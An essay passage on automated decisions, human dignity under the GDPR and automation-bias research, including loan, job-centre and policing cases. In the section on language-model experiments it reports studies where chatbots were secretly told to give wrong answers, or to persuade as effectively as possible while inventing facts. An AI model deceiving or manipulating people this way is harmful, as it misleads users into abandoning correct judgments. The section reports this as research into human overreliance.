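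Accuracy matters on this account in a way that it does not on the others. A clerk who follows the score because he has studied its record and knows that it predicts defaults better than he can has not abdicated anything. Doctors rely on blood tests for the same reason, and most patients would be alarmed if they did not. A doctor would still notice a result that made no sense for the patient, and a responsible clerk should stay alert to such cases too. But if he follows the score only because that is easier, he still wrongs the person judged even when the score is accurate, because he was merely lucky that it was.

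If responsible reliance is acceptable, step 2 needs evidence that people agree with machines without good grounds, not just evidence that they usually agree.

### Is it an insult to be judged by a machine?

Bygrave suggests that merely being judged by a machine may insult a person's dignity, whether or not anyone defers to the machine. As a moral claim, this rests on the idea that an insult wrongs people by what it expresses. A bank that lets software judge an applicant's reliability might imply that she is not worth ten minutes of anyone's time.

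Whether a decision offends the dignity of the person judged cannot depend only on whether she feels insulted. Bygrave describes someone who uses a bank's fully automated loan service and is happy with the terms it offers, unaware that the program has ignored details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. The service has let her down even though she feels no insult. Other people may resent machines that do them no harm, which is why Bygrave also required that others find the person's reaction reasonable.

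If the insult depends on what others find reasonable, it depends on custom. In 2000, Bygrave thought fully automated decisions of this kind were still far from widespread, and an applicant might well have expected a person to read her form. Today, people who apply for credit online mostly expect an instant answer from a computer. If the insult lies in disappointed expectations, it has largely faded, although the treatment is the same. That is hard to reconcile with the view that dignity is a worth people have regardless of what anyone thinks. It would also mean that a bank could avoid insulting people by hiding the software behind a clerk's signature, as in version B.

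On a better version of the idea, the treatment insults the applicant if she could reasonably resent it knowing all about it. That depends largely on the bank's justification, which Bygrave also mentions. Some applicants would be satisfied to learn that automation makes loans cheaper. Fewer would be satisfied to learn that the bank had not wanted to hear from them. Since the insult depends on whether the bank had a good reason for withholding an assessment, appealing to it cannot replace an explanation of why she was entitled to one.

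### Dignity and cognitive sovereignty

Bygrave separates dignity from cognitive sovereignty, which is people's interest in understanding themselves and their surroundings. He thinks they are entitled to that understanding. The term comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in the 1980s that people in modern societies depend on experts to tell them what endangers them, and so become unable to judge for themselves what is harming them.

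Bygrave drops Beck's suggestion that people should be able to work things out mainly by themselves, and accepts that they may depend on others for their knowledge as long as they can get it and use it. If a consumer group explains to the applicant how credit scores work, her cognitive sovereignty improves. Groups can also share an interest in cognitive sovereignty. The residents of a district might want to know why so many of them receive low scores, which none of them could learn from a single letter.

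People are entitled to this understanding because they have dignity. Bygrave argues that self-awareness is part of what gives them their status, and that they learn who they are partly by learning where they stand in relation to others. But cognitive sovereignty, which refers to what people are able to understand, is distinct from dignity, which refers to their innate worth and their treatment as ends.

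In practice, an explanation and a human assessment can also occur separately. Suppose the bank sends the applicant a clear and complete explanation of her score, but no human being ever considers her case. She fully understands her situation but has nobody to talk to. If the clerk in version C instead weighs her case with great care but sends a refusal without reasons, a person has assessed her, but she does not know why she was refused.

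So the two interests call for different remedies. Cognitive sovereignty supports a right to an explanation, and Bygrave finds this interest expressed more clearly in the GDPR's duties to inform people about automated decisions than in Article 22. But cognitive sovereignty gives no particular reason to prefer a human decision. Bygrave stresses that people can be just as opaque as machines, and mentions the cronyism that has governed the allocation of nursery places in France.

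He concedes that simpler words such as "insight" or "awareness" could serve as well, but suggests that a weightier term may be useful against organisations that want to keep their methods secret. The distinction is worth keeping even for readers who dislike the term, because some complaints that people make in the name of dignity are about not understanding a decision, and a good explanation would answer them without any human review.

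### Is dignity too vague to decide anything?

This disagreement leads to the objection that "dignity" has no definite meaning. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the objection famous in 2003, when she called dignity a useless concept, arguing that it meant no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate that followed, quotes her claim that medical ethics could eliminate the concept "without any loss of content".

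Lawyers make a similar complaint. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, argues that beyond a basic minimum there is little agreement within or between countries on what dignity requires. Judges can give the word whatever meaning suits local circumstances, so it increases their discretion when it should guide it.

Waldron recounts that Canada's Supreme Court placed human dignity at the centre of its discrimination law in 1999 and gave this up in 2008. The court had come to regard dignity as abstract and subjective, and found that it had become an additional burden on the claimants it was supposed to help. The loan applicant could face the same burden if the law protected her only against violations of dignity. She would have to prove both that no human being had looked at her case and that the bank's procedure had demeaned her.

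Macklin's critics reply that dignity covers more than autonomy does. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if the two were equivalent, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, a conclusion that only some libertarians would accept. It adds that the same method could be used to eliminate talk of rights. *Dignity as recognition respect* starts from the cases of three gravely ill infants and argues that dignity extends to people who cannot act as agents. Suppose an authority uses software to calculate the care of a man with severe dementia. He has no view to express and few choices to make, but approving the software's result without assessing his case seems no more acceptable than doing so for anyone else.

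McCrudden partly answers his own objection. He does not want courts to abandon dignity, because he thinks it contributes to how they interpret human rights even though it gives those rights no agreed content. A vague value can also be a good reason for a fairly precise rule. None of the conditions in Article 22 mentions dignity, so the applicant does not have to show that anyone injured hers. The Canadian court ran into difficulty because it had made dignity a test that claimants had to pass.

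The reply works as long as the wording of the rule settles the case. Sometimes the wording is unclear, and McCrudden's criticism is strongest then. A court deciding whether the clerk's quick signature takes version B outside Article 22 will probably want to know what the article is for, and then the choice between accounts of dignity matters. The court should ask whether the applicant could put her side of the story if the article is meant to secure a hearing, or whether the clerk thought about the case if it is meant to secure responsible judgment.

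### Don't officials who follow rules ignore the individual too?

Suppose the bank has no software. Its clerks must refuse anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. A clerk counts three missed payments and refuses the loan, regardless of the applicant's stay in hospital. Officials apply rules like this all the time, such as pension ages and speed limits. If disregarding people's circumstances violates their dignity, then much ordinary administration does so too, and the argument is not specifically about machines.

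Waldron's lectures suggest a good reply, though they do not discuss automated decisions. He draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that governing people by rules *expresses* respect for them, because it depends on their ability to understand the rules and apply them to their own conduct. For the same reason, Fuller thought that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws was an affront to their dignity as responsible agents.

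An applicant who knows about the three-payment rule can take care not to miss a third payment. She can point out a clerk's miscount, or argue that a payment the bank itself delayed should not count as missed. She can do none of this with a credit score if she does not know which data go into it or how the software weighs them, which makes the score more like a secret law than a public rule.

Waldron adds that law often uses standards as well as mechanical rules, and a standard leaves people to work out for themselves what it requires. A law can tell motorists to slow down by 15 miles per hour when they can see less than a hundred metres, or it can tell them to drive at a reasonable speed in fog. He sees a kind of dignity in the second approach, since ordinary drivers then make the sort of judgment people expect from a judge. Likewise, if the handbook told clerks to refuse applicants who have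 missed payments *without good reason*, the clerk would have to ask about the hospital.

The reply succeeds, but it distinguishes rules that people can know and argue about from predictions that they cannot, which is different from distinguishing humans from machines. A program that applies the published three-payment rule passes Fuller's test, while a clerk who follows a confidential guideline fails it. The reply therefore supports the 1995 directive better than it supports Article 22, because the directive covered only automated evaluations of a person's character or conduct, while Article 22 also covers simple calculations. A motorist who receives an automatic fine knew the speed limit and could have kept to it. If she can contest the reading, it is hard to see how the lack of a human decision-maker has offended her dignity.

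## Do people accept machine verdicts without checking them?

The European Commission predicted in 1992 that people would give a computer's result too much weight. Psychologists have since tested this prediction many times, and the results are more mixed than the argument from dignity assumes. To show deference, a study needs cases in which people follow a machine's wrong answer when they would have been right on their own. Agreement alone is not enough, because a clerk who reads every file will still agree with a good scoring system most of the time.

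Experimenters know the right answers and can make the machine err on purpose. They compare how often people go wrong when the machine is wrong with how often people make the same error unaided. The difference is how often the machine caused the error. A bank can't easily make this comparison, since nobody knows what its clerk would have decided without seeing the machine's score. The bank does have an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the clerk's decision matches the machine's output.

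### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a system decides 90% of loan applications correctly, and a clerk working alone decides 85% correctly. Suppose also that the clerk is equally likely to err whether or not the system does. Both are then right in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and both wrong in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Since the only options are to grant or refuse the loan, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 78% of cases. If the bank's records show 99% agreement, the clerk is probably deferring to the system.

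In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The clerk and the system see the same income, debts and payment history, so a record that makes an applicant look worse than she is will tend to mislead both. This shared information can raise agreement even if the clerk never defers to the system, but only up to a limit. If the system is right in 90% of cases and the clerk in 85%, the system must be right and the clerk wrong in at least 5%, so they can agree in at most 95%. An agreement rate of 99% would mean that the score is changing the clerk's decisions.

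This reasoning requires knowing how accurate the clerk is without the system, which the bank may never have measured. Two assessors who are each right in 99.5% of cases would agree about 99% of the time without seeing each other's work, so a high rate of agreement is little evidence of unchecked acceptance when the cases are easy. A low rate doesn't show that the clerk checks the results, either. He might often overrule the system out of irritation or prejudice and still accept its result unread when it suits him.

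The agreement rate also isn't enough to tell whether deference does any harm. The table shows the expected errors in 1,000 applications, again assuming that errors are independent.

| | System right (900 cases) | System wrong (100 cases) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides alone | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Clerk always follows the system | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The clerk who always follows the system makes 50 fewer errors. But all his errors fall on the 100 applicants whom the system misjudged, and he would have judged 85 of them correctly on his own. Researchers would therefore report a serious problem with this clerk if they studied only cases where the system's advice was wrong, and an improvement if they studied only overall accuracy.

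If the clerk cannot tell the 100 cases from the rest, following the system may be his best policy. Doing so becomes automation bias when he has better evidence and doesn't use it.

### Obeying the machine and missing what it misses

Psychologists distinguish two errors. A commission error means following a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. The clerk commits one if he signs a mistaken refusal when the file in front of him contains the hospital letter. An omission error means overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The clerk commits one if the bank's software marks suspicious applications and he lets a forged payslip through because he took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

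*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors and became a standard starting point for later research. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept the aircraft on target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the computer sometimes failed but the gauges and the map never did. Students could check the computer simply by looking at another part of the screen.

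The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same six events, so this comparison can test the premise about deference. On six other occasions the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students obeyed 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter obeyed every time. Skitka had no comparison group for these errors, because only someone with a computer can receive a false instruction from it. But the students knew that the instruments were always right, so obeying the computer was clearly a mistake and not sensible delegation.

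Across all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the computer was usually right. They were in much the same position as the clerk who always follows the system. The abstract emphasises that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events that the computer missed.

The participants were students earning course credit, and their invented task was to monitor a gauge. The experiment had no equivalent of an applicant who could explain herself. It still shows that people can stop looking at information they know to be better than the machine's, even when looking is easy.

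### Experiments with language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce reasons along with a verdict, whereas a credit score is only a number. These reasons might help people spot a mistake, or might make the mistake more convincing.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the chatbot was right and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny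 "cognitive surrender".

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a much larger figure from the same research, that people accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time. The two figures are compatible because some people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the trick question wrong anyway, and on many questions participants never consulted the chatbot. The 80% measures only how often people accepted wrong advice once they had seen it, so the fall of 15 points is the better estimate of the damage.

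The same article describes another experiment from 2026, in which the researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions, to rule out the defence that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. The share who admitted they did not know the answer fell from 44% to 3%. The design doesn't completely rule out the defence, because people used to chatbots being right may reasonably expect the next one to be right too. The drop in admitted ignorance is perhaps more troubling for human review than the drop in accuracy. A clerk who realises he doesn't know why an applicant missed her payments has a reason to ask her, and an answer on the screen may remove that reason.

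*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared advice that gave only the machine's verdict with advice that included its arguments. In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then received advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. Some students discussed each question with a language model for up to five minutes. Others saw only a single line from "the LLM Assistant" saying which answer was correct.

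The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advice on it was always wrong. After the conversation, 42% of the students abandoned their correct answer, compared with 17% after the single line. The researchers estimated from the students' stated confidence that just under 3% would have switched by chance.

The single line is the closer match to a credit score, and 17% is far from general deference. But these students were almost certain of their answers, unlike a clerk deciding a borderline application. In two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students were unsure about the last question, and the model persuaded them in 84% of conversations. It was no more persuasive on those questions when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. The researchers had also instructed the model to persuade as effectively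 as it could and allowed it to invent facts, so the results for conversations indicate how far deference can go under unfavourable conditions and are less informative about ordinary office software.

### Do experts defer too?

People who decide about loans and benefits do so for a living, so they might resist bad advice better than students do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

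Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if correct ones raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. But it is hard to believe that very experienced radiologists would have misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions on their own.

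The effect looks far smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts' estimates crossed an important threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong suggestions that overturned a correct judgment must have been higher. The experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's, unlike a clerk who finds the score already on his screen.

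Wrong advice also reduced diagnostic accuracy in two other medical experiments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level, although correct ones helped a great deal. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate than a control group that saw no explanation, and correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Automated advice therefore may not produce the overall gain seen among Skitka's students.

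Other experts have been less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics, where an analysis of doctors' notes could not reliably identify which doctors had received a language model's assessment of the patient.

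The survey's explanation is that online workers earn more by working fast and have no incentive to review the recommendations properly. That is plausible, but it isn't entirely reassuring. If it is right, proper review depends on whether the reviewer has the time and a reason to care, and a loan clerk with a long queue of files may be more like an online worker than like a specialist with a patient.

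### People who distrust the machine

People often reject good advice from machines. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on algorithms and organisational responsibility, calls this algorithm aversion, a term it takes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their experiments, published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

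Logg and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results can be reconciled, because Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after watching the algorithm fail, while Logg's generally had not seen it fail. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. People relied heavily on the model from the first question, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and grow more trusting as the model proved itself.

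The same group of people can both follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This comparison depends partly on how often the aid was right, because people can reject correct advice only when they receive it. Still, it counts against the claim that people generally do what the machine recommends.

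People who distrust algorithms and reject their outputs do not necessarily assess the case themselves. A clerk who dismisses every score and refuses an applicant on a hunch has still not assessed her case. The argument from dignity depends on the machine's output displacing human assessment, and aversion to algorithms shows only that this does not always happen.

The most relevant contrary evidence comes from public administration. In 2023 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came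 from an algorithm. The second experiment, with 904 participants, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result.

This finding concerns a preference for machines over human experts, which is not what the flight simulator study measured. People who follow an algorithm and an expert equally often may still follow both too much. The experiments therefore don't show how far officials defer to advice, but they are evidence against the idea that officials defer *because* the adviser is a machine.

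The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suspected that they had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits.

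Selective acceptance is more awkward for defenders of human review than uniform deference would be. Suppose the clerk opens the file only when a refusal surprises him. He then independently assesses applicants who look prosperous to him, but not those who fit his picture of a bad borrower. His agreement rate might be a respectable 90%, and the bank could cite the refusals he overturned as proof that he was thinking, even though he never opened the files of the people he was most likely to misjudge.

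### What makes deference stronger or weaker

People defer more to a machine the harder it is to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Their own knowledge also matters, because it helps them check the output. In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their initial answers were harder to persuade. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often than beginners, though still often. An opaque machine-learning score is hard to check because a clerk can form his own view of the applicant only from other material.

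The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which reviews earlier research, notes that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. In the experiment with tumour cells, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Shaw and Nave found that people followed a faulty chatbot with or without time pressure. Time pressure may matter most for people who would otherwise have checked, and many participants in these experiments would not have checked anyway.

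Feedback strongly affects whether people accept a model's wrong answers. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some of the students who talked to the model learned after each question whether they had been right. On the last question, 67% of these students accepted the wrong answer from a model that had been right four times, and 21% accepted it from a model that had been wrong four times. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be chance, so there was no sign that the model's earlier errors had reduced their trust.

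A bank finds out when someone it lends to stops paying, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody at the bank learns that the score was wrong. The clerk in versions B and C of the loan example therefore gets almost no evidence about mistaken refusals, the errors that the argument from dignity is about. If he behaves like the students, he will not learn to distrust the system in those cases, even after years of using it.

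Bonuses and immediate feedback can lead people to reject faulty AI advice more often, though they may still accept most of it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned a small bonus for correct answers and immediately learned whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% without these incentives.

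Researchers disagree about whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* both report that people who expect to answer for their decisions are less prone to it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability from outside had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The difference would matter to an employer, because requiring a clerk to sign his decisions does not ensure that he feels accountable for them.

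The same pilots tended to remember signals that had never appeared but that fitted their decision. A reviewer who honestly reports that he looked at the file and found it consistent with the score might also be mistaken about what he saw, so his report is weak evidence that he assessed the file independently.

People also differ in how readily they accept a machine's answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, those who trusted AI more also more often accepted its answers without checking them, as did those who scored lower on reasoning ability and on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy thinking resisted the model best.

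### Is apparent objectivity the cause?

The Commission also explained deference by the apparent objectivity of a computer's result. To test this explanation, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only where people think it comes from. Logg and colleagues did this and found that people gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested decisions closer to those of public authorities and found no difference.

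In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed questions with "an advisor", which was sometimes a language model and sometimes another participant. They ended up with the answer the model argued for in 83% of cases, and the answer the human argued for in 65%. The researchers did not tell them which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. The difference is not clear support for the Commission, because the model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it may have persuaded participants more often for that reason.

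The comparison is cleaner among the people who had talked to a human. About half of them wrongly believed that their advisor was an AI, and the human persuaded this half about as often as those who believed they were talking to a person. If machines were persuasive because they looked objective, a human mistaken for a machine should have been somewhat more persuasive. The group was fairly small, at around 120 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

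Skitka tried to find out why people obey a wrong instruction from a computer. They might look at the other evidence and dismiss it because they trust the computer more, which is roughly what the Commission had in mind, or they might never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner with engine trouble. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing, and the students had to decide which one to shut down. They did this 18 times, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges and for the distance to the nearest airport.

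The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer, although some individuals consistently favored one source. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably acted on the computer's instruction without checking the gauges, rather than checking them and rejecting what they showed.

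A scenario on paper makes it easy to be rational because it gives the reader both pieces of evidence and states exactly how far to trust each, help that no clerk has. The result still fits what the students in the simulator said about their computer. They did not think it was always right. They relied on it even though they thought, on average, that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%.

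Beliefs about the machine matter. In the simulator, students who thought the computer made them more accurate, or felt that it took over responsibility for the task, made more errors of both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists seeing a system as superior to one's own judgment among the reasons people follow wrong advice, alongside a preference for mental shortcuts, which it calls a strong predictor. But thinking that a source is competent differs from thinking that it is objective. Patients defer to surgeons they consider competent without needing to believe that surgeons are neutral. None of these experiments separates the two beliefs.

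The evidence therefore supports the Commission's prediction better than its explanation. People often substitute a machine's answer for their own assessment, especially when checking is laborious and nobody will tell them if they are wrong. The most likely reason is that the answer is already available and seems good enough, which would also be true of a trusted colleague's recommendation. If so, deference is less specific to machines than the argument from dignity requires, although software can give a clerk far more ready-made answers than any colleague could.

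Skitka's students were told that the computer made mistakes and that their gauges were always right, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its false instructions. This suggests that apparent objectivity is not the main reason people accept machine verdicts. If it were, a bank could do a lot of good by printing a warning beside each score that the system makes mistakes.

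## What happens to independent assessment in daily work?

In most of the experiments, people use an unfamiliar machine for about an hour and make a few dozen choices. A loan clerk, by contrast, may use the same system for years, under a manager who sets his targets, while the bank changes its routines to fit the system. Clerks in such an office can stop making independent assessments even if nobody there believes that the machine is objective, or even that it works well.

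### How an office stops assessing cases

The most familiar cause is lack of time. Suppose a bank's clerks used to spend 40 minutes on each loan application, so each decided 12 in an eight-hour day. The bank then introduces a credit score. Signing off a score takes two minutes, so the bank raises the target to 60 applications a day, without telling the clerks to stop reading files. A full examination still takes 40 minutes, so a clerk can examine at most nine files. That takes six hours, and he needs most of the remaining two to sign off the other 51. He also has to pick the nine before he has read any of them, most likely by looking at the scores.

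Unequal blame can discourage a clerk from overriding a loan applicant's score, even if he has time to assess the case himself. If he grants a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, his manager will ask him why. If he follows the score and it is wrong, he has only done what everyone does. The bank makes this worse if it demands a written justification for overriding the score but not for accepting it. Suppose a mistaken override brings him 10 units of trouble, mistakenly following the score brings 2, and writing the justification brings 1. If he cares only about avoiding trouble, he will follow the score unless he is about 92% sure that it is wrong. With equal blame and no justification to write, he would override it whenever he was more than 50% sure. Mistaken refusals almost never come to light, so the blame for following one is close to zero, and he will never override a refusal,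 however sure he is that it is wrong.

To make an independent judgment, a clerk also needs information beyond the data used for the score. Before the bank had the score, the clerk might have read a covering letter or talked to the applicant. The software uses neither, so the bank eventually stops asking for letters and holding interviews. The file then contains only the data that went into the score, and even a conscientious clerk who reads it will not learn that the applicant was in hospital.

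Skill declines more slowly. A clerk who has signed off on the software's scores for five years may no longer be good at judging whether a poor record reflects one bad month or a lasting habit, and colleagues who joined during that time never learned how. The loss is hard to notice while the software is running, because nobody makes decisions without it.

These causes reinforce one another, since clerks who have no time to read letters will not miss them if the bank stops collecting them. Some causes are easier to reverse than others. The bank can hire more clerks or drop the written justification within months. It can ask new applicants for letters again, but it cannot recover what past applicants would have written. If nobody in the office can still judge a borrower unaided, rebuilding that ability takes years and requires someone who can teach it.

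### Poland's job centres

Between May 2014 and June 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the system in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions, taking eight from the register and the rest from what a counsellor entered during an interview. About a third of people were put in the third profile, for those furthest from the labour market, and most of them received no offer of support.

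Counsellors could change the profile the software assigned. According to ministry figures, they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. So about half of them had seen a result they were prepared to correct, but very few corrected results regularly.

Counsellors had little time to assess each person. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors also risked more blame for changing a profile than for accepting it. To change one, they had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared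 trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The questionnaire also limited what counsellors could record. It listed 22 possible reasons why someone might find it hard to take a job, but not homelessness or a criminal record. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from unemployed people, who therefore could not correct a wrong answer. They also had no right to appeal against the profile. In its handbook, the ministry suggested changing a profile when the person's attitude did not match the answers, presenting the override partly as a defence against cheating.

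But the 0.58% figure overstates how much the computer decided. Counsellors could get a different result by choosing different answers. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Some made sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile, whatever the score would have been. The ministry's statistics count all of these cases as agreement with the computer. Counsellors were still using their own judgment, but neither the ministry nor the unemployed person could see it, and it did not necessarily help that person. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) also found that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while some treated it as one part of a wider diagnosis and others adjusted the profile to what the person expected.

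Staff often followed the system even when they were critical of it. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports a ministry survey of 327 job centres from spring 2016. In 44.6% of them, staff said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, examined why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm rarely corrected it, and found the reasons largely in policy and in how the offices were organised. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, adds the counsellors' professionalism and the technology itself, and notes that earlier research had focused on the limits of human cognition.

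The Polish case therefore mainly shows that counsellors accepted the software's profiles because they had little time and risked more blame for overriding them. It is poor evidence of justified reliance, because many offices doubted that the tool was useful, or for the European Commission's idea that people are misled by a computer's apparent objectivity. Better data could confirm this. More overrides in offices with fewer unemployed people per counsellor would suggest that time was the cause, and a rise in overrides once counsellors no longer had to justify them would suggest that blame was. A second, unhurried counsellor could also have interviewed a sample of people without the software, to show how many profiles they would have changed.

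Poland's state auditors criticised the system in terms close to the argument from dignity. According to Flaszyńska, they found that compulsory profiling had stopped job seekers from being treated as individuals and subjects in their own right. They did not claim that any particular counsellor had been careless.

### Police and VioGén in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers choose protection measures according to the risk level, from occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

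Officers may depart from the VioGén risk score, but rarely do. A 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Ten years later, officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

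A high rate of agreement does not prove that officers defer to the scores. Limits on how they can intervene may also inflate the rate. AlgorithmWatch mentions that officers can raise a score but does not say whether they can lower one. If they cannot, every officer who thinks a score is too high counts as agreeing with it.

The outcomes are grim, but they do not settle the matter either. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women the system rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

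These numbers show that the score misses many women in serious danger. Judging the score also requires knowing what share of all the women it places in the two lowest categories. If it placed 80% of all the women there, but only 56% of those killed, it would still separate higher from lower risk to some extent. Judging the officers requires knowing whether they would have recognised the danger without the score, which the killings alone cannot show.

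Fear of blame should have a different effect here than in a bank or a job centre. No officer wants to have left a murdered woman at "low risk", so one would expect officers to raise scores often. Officers may leave scores unchanged because they trust them, because they can point to them afterwards to protect themselves, or because they know that their station could not provide more protection anyway. The published figures fit deference, justified reliance and lack of time about equally well.

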